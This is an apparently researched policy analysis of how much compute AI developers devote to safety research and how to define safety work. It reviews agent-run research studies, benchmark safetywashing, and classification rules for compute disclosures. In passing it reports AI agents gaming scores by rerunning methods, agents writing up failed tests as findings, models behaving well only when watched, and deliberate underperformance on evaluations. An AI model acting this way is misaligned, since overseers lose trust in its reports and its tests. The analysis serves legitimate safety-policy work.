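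That comparison involved 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

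The headline figures for deception exaggerate the difference further. The agents closed 85 percent of the gap, an average of the best methods from several search runs. The six researchers who worked on deception closed 20 percent, an average of single proposals. According to Anthropic, Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20 percent.

In another comparison, 30 new runs that started from a researcher's idea performed about as well as 30 that started from a direction the agents chose. This differs from the April result, possibly because agents can draw on a large existing literature about these failures. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods used one published technique.

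The check on general capability was coarse and could only catch drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the methods still passed. Cheating was a smaller problem. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly for rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Its best solution closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Nobody has tested whether such gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

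#### Research without an automatic score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that no benchmark can grade. The agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and a separate budget for chips. Researchers from the original teams then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

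They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses resembled the original authors' hypotheses. But they abandoned these after weak tests on small datasets and wrote up the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

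Both runs ended with more than half of the model credits unspent, although the agents could see the balance and had instructions encouraging them to use it. A larger budget would probably have made no difference.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. However, a repeat of one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models. The contrast with the August study is informative because both used Claude Opus 4.8, which made rapid progress when a benchmark scored every attempt but poor progress when it had to judge the quality of its own work.

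### What a production function predicts

Economists describe how inputs combine into output with a production function. A simple one for safety research is:

S = A · C^a · L^(1−a)

S is the amount of safety progress, C is compute, L is research labour, and A is everything else that affects productivity, such as better methods. The exponent a is about the percentage increase in safety progress that results from a 1 percent increase in compute.

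The figures in this paragraph use an illustrative value of a = 0.3. Doubling compute with the same staff increases output by 23 percent (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), while doubling the staff with the same compute increases it by 62 percent. To double output through compute alone, a developer would need ten times as much compute. Raising safety's share of research compute from 6 to 10 percent, with total compute and the number of researchers unchanged, would increase safety progress by about 17 percent.

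This formula assumes that compute and labour can replace each other to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. At σ = 1 the formula applies, and at higher values one input can replace the other more easily. The table shows how much output grows when compute increases and labour stays the same. It starts from a balanced mix in which 1 percent more compute raises output by 0.3 percent, except at σ = 0, where extra compute adds nothing.

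| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Compute doubles | Compute grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 37% |
| 1 | 23% | 100% |
| 2.58 | 27% | 192% |

When compute doubles, the elasticity σ matters little unless it is close to zero. It matters much more for a tenfold increase, because at 0.5 a shortage of researchers soon limits what a team can do with extra chips. The result also depends on the team's initial balance of researchers and compute. If σ is zero, doubling compute doubles the output of a team with twice as many researchers as its compute can support, but adds nothing if the team already has spare compute.

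*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest the two are good substitutes. This approach gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

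Their second model counts experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw compute. As training runs grow, each such experiment needs more chips, so a company can add compute every year without running more of these experiments. This model gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that experiments and researchers cannot replace each other at all.

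The data cannot settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. The estimates also describe AI research in general, and safety research may differ. The second model is still useful for policy. If a safety team's compute doubles while the largest training runs grow fourfold, the team can run only half as many experiments near the frontier as before.

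#### When compute can do the work of researchers

AI agents make L depend partly on compute. Suppose a team has ten human researchers and runs agents that do as much work as ten more. Doubling all of its compute doubles both the experiments and the agents' labour, so L rises from 20 to 30. With a = 0.3, output rises by 64 percent, compared with 23 percent if L were fixed. If agents supplied all the labour, doubling compute would double output.

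Some research tasks may still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that complement one another, some of which only humans can do. In this model, extra AI labour helps less and less unless better AI also reduces the share of tasks that need humans. If people had to do a fifth of the work and agents finished the rest instantly, a project could go at most five times as fast. Anthropic expects this kind of bottleneck in its own work, where agents may soon write code faster than people can review it.

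A developer also has to divide its compute between running agents and running the experiments they design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, experimental compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. A grant restricted to experiments could leave a team without enough compute to run its agents, and credits for running a model are little help to a team whose agents have no compute for training.

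### What counts as progress

The production function doesn't specify how to measure S. Most studies use benchmark scores, but some safety benchmarks improve whenever models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how common this was.

They first built a general capability score from the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results on a common scale and used the weighted combination that captured the most variation between models, about 71 percent. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. They repeated the comparison with training compute in place of the capability score, for models whose compute they could find or estimate. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite rankings.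 In every row below, a higher benchmark score means a safer result.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral norms) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench (giving answers people prefer) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPQA (hard science questions, used to study oversight) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
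| Discrim-Eval (avoiding bias in decisions) | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human-written jailbreaks (resisting them) | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI (avoiding harmful conduct in text games) | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy (not repeating the user's errors) | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons) | −0.88 | −0.91 |

A developer could probably improve its results on the first four benchmarks just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing", and they found that around half of the benchmarks they examined were open to it. Whether a benchmark was open to it could depend on the formula used. One common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of 0.20.

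A property that improves with capability can still be important. Ren and colleagues argue that it will probably improve anyway, so safety researchers should concentrate on problems that persist or get worse as models grow. By the same reasoning, a funder gets little additional safety from compute used to raise a score that would rise in the next model without that work.

Later work supports the warning but shows a less consistent pattern. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models would choose to use dangerous capabilities, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reran agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and found that the correlation depended heavily on the metric. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, one metric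 had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, while another, the share of harmless records correctly recognised, had a correlation of 0.16. On the benchmark's official metric, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would outscore five of the 21 models with valid results.

Small samples were also misleading. When Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models, the correlation was 0.85 rather than 0.16. Two safety benchmarks appeared to conflict strongly across seven models, but the conflict disappeared across 18. The individual correlations in *Safetywashing* come from at most 26 chat models, so they may also be unstable, although chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between ETHICS and sycophancy.

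One remedy is to compare a model with itself before and after a safety method is applied. The August study of automated researchers did this, and its models became slightly worse at following instructions, so a general gain in capability is unlikely to explain its results. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such a norm once a benchmark becomes popular, but a funder can make the comparison a condition of the grant.

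### Where compute is the binding limit

Compute most clearly limits research on models near the frontier, such as checking whether methods from small models still work on larger ones, training interpretability tools on large models, and studying failures that appear only when agents work for days. Chen and colleagues expect studies of such long-running agents to slow automated safety research, because each attempt would need many long runs instead of 30 minutes on one chip. Compute for research near the frontier also has to grow with the largest models, or fewer experiments will be possible.

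For automated research on problems with a reliable score, compute is not yet the main limit inside a large developer. The April study cost about $18,000. Anthropic's safety research may have used roughly $360 million of compute in the first half of 2026, enough for 20,000 such studies, but nobody has 20,000 well-designed alignment problems with scores that agents cannot game. But even a modest grant could let an academic group with only a few chips run studies of this kind for the first time.

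Compute rarely limits conceptual work, the design of those problems and scores, or open-ended research in which someone has to recognise a dead end. For now, these areas need experienced people more than they need compute. Better agents may change this, though whether their work would count as safety research is a separate question.

Before granting compute, a funder can ask a team how much of its last allocation it used, which experiments it had to cancel or shrink, and what it would run first with twice as much. A team with specific large experiments waiting to run is probably short of compute. If a team left half of its budget unspent, as the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did, something other than compute is limiting its work.

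## Defining safety research by aim, subject or effect

A compute rule needs a definition of safety research that someone can apply to a particular project. The provisional definition, based on what the research is meant to do, is good enough for discussion but weak as a legal text. A workable definition has to sort the clear cases correctly and remain reliable when the company describing the project benefits from a generous reading.

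Almost everyone would call it safety research to test whether a model behaves differently when given signs that nobody is watching, and almost nobody would say the same of developing a faster training algorithm. Many projects fall between these two. Suppose a developer trains a critic, a model that finds mistakes in another model's code. The critic can help people supervise a model whose work they could not check alone, but the developer can also use it to clean up training data, which makes the next model a better programmer.

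A rule could classify this project by its aim, subject, method or effect:

| Definition by | Question about the project | What an auditor could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Does it seek to reduce harm from AI? | Research plans, interviews with staff |
| Subject | Does it belong to a listed field? | Titles and descriptions |
| Method | Does it look for worst cases, or for how the model works inside? | The design of the experiments |
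| Effect | Does it improve safety more than a general gain in capability would? | Test results before and after |

### Research that aims to reduce harm

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the simplest definition, which they call the Safety Conception. Under it, a project is AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, whatever researchers now mean by the term. They think a good concept explains why the field's typical projects belong together and helps reduce harm when people use it.

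Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject two narrower definitions. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic harms from future systems. They object that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and that its central questions are much the same whichever harm a researcher has in mind. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. The Engineering Conception counts only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. That would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, as well as proposals to license large training runs.

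The Safety Conception is broad, but it doesn't cover every ethical question about AI. It leaves out research on whether an AI system's power over people is legitimate, on justice for people it has already harmed, and on new forms of political representation, because that research has other goals. The definition also fits the clear cases, since it includes the experiment on unobserved behaviour and excludes the faster training algorithm.

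A definition by aim is much harder to enforce. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that their concept would reduce harm, but they assume a research community that ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. A company with a quota to fill may rank them by how much they help its products. A critic model would qualify if the team's plan mentioned supervision, but the same code on the same chips would not if the plan mentioned training data. An auditor can read the plan, ask who requested the work and check what the company did with the results. But the company's own staff write most of these records and would soon learn which words qualify.

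The same problem came up in the comments on Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research*. One reader proposed defining alignment research as research whose main goal is to make AI systems aligned, arguing that goals are easier to judge than long-term impact because people usually state them. Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, replied that grants would then go to people who expressed the right beliefs. The definition might exclude an interpretability researcher driven mostly by curiosity, but it would include a team that trained a frontier model to study its alignment. The reader answered that the definition was advice for researchers choosing what to work on, and agreed that funders should ask whether a proposal looks useful, whatever its author intends.

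Ngo's example of the frontier model would create a large loophole in a compute rule. The hypothetical developer in the discussion of baselines used 60 units of compute for R&D, including 30 for one large training run and 3 for safety research. If it could count the training run as safety research because it planned to study the resulting model, safety's share of R&D compute would rise from 5 to 55 percent.

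### Lists of qualifying fields

A law can avoid questions about intentions by listing the fields that count. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, does this in a 2025 memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*. It proposes a 25 percent tax credit for investment in eight areas:

- AI governance, such as oversight frameworks and risk management
- AI security, meaning protection against attacks and unauthorised access
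- AI safety, which here means only robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- bias and fairness
- alignment with human values
- transparency, including interpretability
- data privacy
- human-AI collaboration

To qualify, a company must spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public policy for managing risks as its models become more capable.

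Lists are easy to apply. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives instructions for classifying papers as AI safety or AI ethics from the title and abstract alone. An auditor could classify the projects in a developer's register the same way, although here too the developer writes the titles.

The harder question is which fields belong on the list. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing, gives a short list of alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. The three lists agree on only part of the field:

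| Field | ARI | *Mind the Gap!* | *Risk Ceilings* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Included | Included | Included |
| Interpretability | Included | Included | Included |
| Testing and evaluation | Not named | Not named | Included |
| Bias and privacy | Included | Ethics, not safety | Not named |
| Governance | Included | Ethics, not safety | Not named |
| Conventional cybersecurity | Unauthorised access included | Excluded | Not named |

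Researchers who use the word "safety" may disagree about what it covers. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system. Research on resisting jailbreaks is security work under that definition, but other researchers treat resistance to attackers as a core area of safety.

Lists of safety topics also go out of date. Ngo notes that the typical attack on an AI system used to be an altered picture that an image model would misclassify. Now it is often a jailbreak, and he expects future attacks to make models actively try to cause harm. A list from the earlier period that named image attacks would be nearly useless today. Broader terms such as "adversarial robustness" stay useful for longer, but a company can also stretch them to cover more kinds of work.

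ARI's last category, human-AI collaboration, is the easiest to stretch. The memo describes it as research on effective ways for people and AI to interact, which could include much of the design work on a commercial coding assistant. Suppose a developer spent $100 million last year on research in the eight areas and $50 million on designing its assistant. If it spends the same amounts this year but reports both as qualifying research, its reported total rises to $150 million. Unless the tax authority recalculated last year's figure under the new labels, the company would appear to meet the requirement to exceed last year's spending, and a 25 percent credit on the increase alone would pay it $12.5 million.

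ARI leaves the definitions to the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service, which may consult agencies with more technical knowledge. The list is therefore only a starting point, and tax officials would have to decide whether work like the critic counts as alignment. The duty to publish gives some protection because outsiders could see what a company had claimed. The AI Futures Project would rely on publication instead of a fine distinction between safety and capabilities.

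### Looking for worst cases and internal causes

Ngo thinks people should judge research by how it approaches its subject. Most machine learning research is meant to improve a model's average performance, but alignment researchers mainly want to prevent its worst behaviour, which may be very rare and appear only when the model predicts that nobody will notice. Ngo compares this with cybersecurity. Every software engineer could in principle build secure systems, but security takes different skills and usually gets neglected unless it is some team's main job.

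*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly distinguishes mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, from alignment research, which has to show what nobody can make it do. A model that handles 99.9 percent of ten million requests properly still fails 10,000 times, and its average score doesn't show whether those failures are spelling mistakes or leaked passwords.

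Ngo's other criterion is whether the research explains how a model works. Engineers try to make a system work. Behaviourist scientists study its behaviour from outside, and cognitivist scientists study what happens inside it. Combining the two criteria gives nine types of research, for which Ngo offers these examples:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling up models | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Adversarial robustness |
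| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

RLHF trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise models with more knowledge than their supervisors. AI control aims to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its developers. Agent foundations is the theory of how goal-directed systems reason. Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom right of the table and capabilities research as work near the top left. He puts most machine learning research in a third category, applications research, because it improves performance on narrow tasks and is unlikely to affect AI systems in general.

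The experiment on unobserved behaviour is near the alignment corner and the faster training algorithm is near the capabilities corner, as they should be. But the critic is a tool for scalable oversight, which is in the exact centre of the table. Some work with an obvious safety purpose would be even further from the alignment corner. The training methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found for reducing sycophancy and deception were engineering, judged mostly by average benchmark scores, so they would be close to the capabilities corner.

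Readers of the post raised other difficulties. One doubted that moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations would help, and suggested it might even do harm. Ngo agreed that a project's place on the spectrum should also depend on how feasible it is. A later reviewer on the same page argued that "average" is unclear without saying which situations to average over. The reviewer preferred to distinguish fragile methods, which are good enough if developers can fail and try again, from robust ones, which developers need if they cannot tolerate even one failure. They also wanted to credit precise theories and research on the human side of alignment, since people are often confused about what they want.

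Ngo designed these criteria to guide researchers, and he concedes that the placement of each field is subjective. A regulator could still use part of them. An auditor can check whether an experiment searches for failures and reports the worst ones it finds, which is harder to fake than a statement of purpose. This check would not be enough by itself, because companies also look for worst cases in their products. For example, a developer might run thousands of tests to make sure that its coding agent never deletes a customer's files, and it would have good commercial reasons to do so even if no rule required it.

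### Safety gains relative to capability

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask whether a project improves the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. They argue that greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety, since a smarter model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. A method that raises a safety score by making the model smarter may therefore not improve overall safety. They call capability spillover a "capabilities externality".

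They suggest that researchers measure both how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it changes scores that track general capability. The comparison needs a reference point, because safety scores often rise with capability. Suppose that among ordinary models, each extra point of general accuracy comes with half a point on a test of detecting unusual inputs. Two methods each raise detection by 6 points, and a company could advertise either one as a six-point safety improvement. The first raises accuracy by 2 points, which explains 1 point of the gain, so the other 5 are a real improvement in the balance between safety and capability. The second raises accuracy by 12 points, which explains the entire gain.

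These numbers are invented, but Hendrycks and Mazeika found the same pattern in image models. More accurate models were generally better at detecting anomalies, and some methods improved detection without substantially raising accuracy. This test addresses capability spillover directly and, unlike a research plan, produces a number that others can reproduce.

Research is hard to classify by its effect in advance, yet a regulator or research director has to allocate chips before an experiment starts. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which safety benchmarks would turn out to be independent of general capability, and the wider consequences of research can take years to appear. Ngo points out that RLHF made models more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks, and that interpretability may help developers get more capable behaviour out of their models. The Machine Intelligence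 Research Institute, an early alignment group, kept its work on agent foundations secret partly because it feared the work would also advance capabilities. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

Much valuable research would also score zero. An experiment that reveals a model's deception does not make that model more honest, and a failed attempt at a new safety method improves nothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves call it simplistic to require researchers to show that all their work directly reduces risk. They also count indirect factors, such as better monitoring tools, a company's safety culture and the amount of compute its safety team gets.

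They also reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study the dangers of stronger systems. They reply that plenty of neglected safety problems need no such advance, and that other researchers will improve capabilities anyway. Amodei points out that researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023. This makes access to strong models more important, but safety researchers can study the models that the rest of the company trains, so the compute used to train them need not count as safety compute.

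In a compute rule, measured effects are more useful for correcting the count afterwards than for deciding which projects qualify. A developer could allocate chips using a list of fields and written research plans, then test the completed methods for spillover. If the critic mainly improved the next model's programming, the auditor could count only part of its compute as safety research, or none. The developer should name the tests before the project begins, because a company that chooses them afterwards can usually find a pair of benchmarks that make its work look good. The auditor could also keep some tests secret.

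### Present harms or catastrophe

Whether a rule defines safety research by aim, subject or effect, someone has to decide which harms it covers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a narrow definition, in which AI safety means long-term concerns about alignment and hostile superintelligence, while bias and intellectual property belong to AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want one field for all of these harms, and say that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

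Official documents have used both senses. In *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), Victor Zhenyi Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor later vetoed. The Blueprint treats discrimination and bias as safety problems that arise when a system operates normally. SB 1047 concentrated on mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a loose idea that lets different communities cooperate without agreeing on a definition. That looseness can help build a coalition for a law, but in a rule that reserves a percentage of compute for safety, it would let the developer choose whichever meaning is cheapest.

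Under the broad definition, a compute policy would support tests of discrimination in hiring systems, protection of personal data in training sets, and research on misinformation, alongside work on catastrophic risks. A policy using the narrow definition would support experiments on deception, control of AI agents, and alignment methods that might still work in much more capable systems. IFP's proposed incentives would also cover research on society's resilience.

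Those who favour the broad definition argue that present harms are real, while the benefits of preventing future ones are uncertain. Wang cites algorithms that discriminated against women and racial minorities in hiring long before generative AI became common, and objects that talking about risks to all humanity obscures who is being hurt now. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that research on current systems is easier to assess. They also worry that a narrow definition would let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They answer the objection that catastrophic risks would get less attention by saying that work on these risks would still get priority wherever it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that other work would often prevent more.

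That reply is less convincing for a minimum share, because the developer, rather than an impartial funder, chooses among the eligible projects. Customers already dislike models that insult them or invent facts, so a company could fill a broad quota with work on these problems and do nothing about loss of control. Compute also does little to address some present harms. An audit of a hiring system probably depends more on access to records and to the people affected than on thousands of chips.

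How broadly a policy defines safety research should depend on the policy's purpose. If a government wants safety research to keep up with automated AI development, a narrow definition fits better, because a broad one would let a developer comply by doing privacy research, which doesn't reduce the risk of safety research falling behind. A government that wants to address both catastrophic risks and present harms could set separate minimums, such as 8 percent and 2 percent, instead of a combined 10 percent. Research that serves both purposes, such as removing dangerous and hateful material from training data, would count toward only one minimum.

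### The claim that alignment is a capability

Some sceptics doubt that anyone can draw a line between safety and capabilities research. The opening post of an online discussion, *Alignment and capabilities*, starts from a common definition of alignment as getting a system to do what its programmer or user intends. The programmers of a chess system intend it to win, so a system that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned. The post also points out that debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, was proposed as an alignment method but also made image classification more accurate. The questioner later added that GPT-4 follows users' intentions better than GPT-3, mainly because of additional compute. If this reasoning is right, nearly all capabilities research is alignment research, and any developer already meets any minimum set for safety compute.

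One reply separates what a system is trying to do from how well it succeeds. A chess program that loses every game may still be trying to win. On this view, faster chips and better training algorithms advance capability but not alignment, because they make the system more likely to succeed without changing what it is trying to do. Even if "capability" covers everything that makes AI more useful, alignment is only a very small part of it. The reply compares a misaligned AI to a highly competent person with no compassion. Such an AI could plan, invent and earn large profits for its owners for as long as they could keep it under control.

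Other evidence shows that more capable models can be less safe. In the study by Ren and colleagues, more capable models were more sycophantic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that an assessor might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design weapons.

A stricter reply in a LessWrong discussion of the same question reserves "alignment" for methods that keep working after AI becomes much more capable than people. This definition is clear in theory, and the questioner largely accepted it for the risk of human extinction. But nobody can yet test a method on such a system, so a regulator could not apply the definition to a project today. The questioner also pointed out that the definition leaves open how to classify methods such as RLHF, which make current models both more obedient and more useful.

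The sceptics are right that alignment and capabilities research overlap, and the overlap gives companies a reason to do some alignment work even without a compute rule. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* encourages researchers and organisations to choose projects that advance both, partly because they have incentives to do so. There is therefore less need for a compute rule to cover such projects. The rule can exclude much of the work that makes models follow customers' instructions, even where that work also makes them safer, and reserve compute for problems that customers are unlikely to notice, such as a model that behaves well only while it is being watched.

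## Sorting real projects into safety and capabilities work

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out a procedure for classifying a developer's computing jobs. Each company would log all the compute it uses, sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen want to move compute away from capabilities research, so they classify each project by whether it makes AI more capable, regardless of whether it also makes AI safer.

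### Counting any capability effect

Under this test, work counts as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it improves safety as well. Dean and Larsen give four central cases:

- experiments to improve algorithms and data
- generating or filtering data
- training more capable models
- running models inside the company in support of any of these

AI systems and human reviewers would share the sorting. A faster training algorithm is clearly capabilities work, and an experiment on whether a model behaves differently when unobserved is probably not. The critic model that finds mistakes in code becomes capabilities work once the developer uses it to clean up training data, whatever its original purpose. The test is stricter than the rule Anthropic used in July 2026, which assigned compute to capabilities when a project served both purposes equally. A project that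 is mostly about safety but slightly improves capabilities would presumably count as safety work under Anthropic's rule but not under this test.

Dean and Larsen invent a disclosure for a company that uses 66 percent of its compute for capabilities, including 2 percent for customer conversations that it later trains on. Serving other customers takes 19 percent, classifiers that check for misuse take 4 percent, and 7 percent is idle. The remaining 4 percent goes to non-capabilities R&D, which makes up about 6 percent of the company's R&D compute. That is close to Anthropic's estimate of its own safety share.

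It isn't entirely clear how much a project can improve capabilities and still count as non-capabilities work. The general test excludes work with "any" positive effect, but the definition of non-capabilities R&D allows "minimal" effects, and the definition of internal safety inference excludes only "significant" ones. On the strictest reading, almost nothing would qualify, because nearly any finding about a model might help someone improve it. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use non-capabilities compute in ways that greatly advance capabilities. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, they add that they published quickly because of the urgency and are not very confident in any particular detail.

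In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue that such a test should err toward counting too much as capabilities work. They want limits on capabilities compute to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjust or reframe their projects to escape the label. They also want a rule simple enough that reasonable experts would largely agree on how it classifies a project. Wrongly counting a project as capabilities work does little harm to these goals, but wrongly exempting one could undo the slowdown.

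Westover and Sheffield reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They want companies to be able to use their remaining compute for safety, and they think giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", among other uses. If reviewers found the boundaries too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both of these exemptions. Without the safety exemption, safety research would count towards the limit on capabilities compute.

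The exemption for product development also means that non-capabilities work isn't the same as safety work. A team that adapts a finished model to an insurance company's forms may add nothing to general capability, but it doesn't make AI safer either. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) suggests a separate category for safety R&D. A rule that sets a minimum share of compute for safety needs such a category, and reviewers would have to ask both whether a project advances capabilities and whether it reduces harm.

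### Preference training as a disputed case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or preference training, began partly as alignment research. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a system goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A separate model learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained to earn high scores from that model. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

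Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to language models, and the capability spillover was large. Ouyang and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model contained no more knowledge than GPT-3 but used what it had much more effectively. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

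Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that in the simplest plausible approaches to alignment, people evaluate what an AI system does and train it on their evaluations. Researchers needed to get a basic version working before they could study harder problems, such as actions whose consequences people can't judge. He also thought that avoiding the method would have led people to underestimate AI systems for longer, and that progress would have been more abrupt once they realized what the systems could do. But he didn't think all progress in preference training was progress in alignment.

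Critics can reply that companies had strong commercial reasons to develop preference training anyway. In that case, safety researchers mainly sped up its arrival, and the success of chatbots brought more money into capabilities research. The method also rewards answers that people approve of, which can teach a model to flatter them or to hide its mistakes.

Christiano's argument is a good reason to have funded the early experiments, but it doesn't justify counting preference training as safety research today. Developers now use it to make nearly every commercial chatbot more useful, and they would continue without a compute rule. A rule could still count experiments on where the method fails as safety research, for example when the people giving feedback can't tell a correct proof from a convincing wrong one. If such an experiment produced a better training method, it would probably count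 as capabilities work under Dean and Larsen's test.

### Interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations

Interpretability research has had less spillover into capabilities. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues wanted to improve a type of language model that could process long texts with less computation than a Transformer. They diagnosed its weaknesses with small artificial tasks, including one based on interpretability research into how Transformers repeat earlier patterns. They then designed a new component that performed well on these tasks. The interpretability research helped them build a better model, although that was not its purpose.

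The case for counting interpretability as safety research is that a model may behave well only while someone is watching. Behavioural tests might then miss a problem that could still be visible in the model's internal activity. But engineers can use the same tools to diagnose a failing training run. Most interpretability projects probably have little effect on capabilities, but the topic alone doesn't establish that. A reviewer could count a search for signs of deception as safety work and the diagnosis of a failed training run as capabilities work, even if both used the same software.

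Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The tests don't improve the model, and developers need the results to know which safeguards it requires. But evaluators have to find out what a model can do at its best, which may require training it. The AI Futures Project worries that companies might make models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research, and suggests detecting this by training the models further on AI research tasks. That training might also make a model better at building its successor.

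The evaluation can remain a safety project if the company deletes the retrained model and keeps the test tasks out of its ordinary training. If the company keeps the model or trains on the tasks, the same compute has helped to train a more capable model. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the company did with the results as well as what the experiment measured. This also applies to automatically scored tests, which a developer can easily turn into reinforcement learning exercises.

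### Classifiers, monitoring and security

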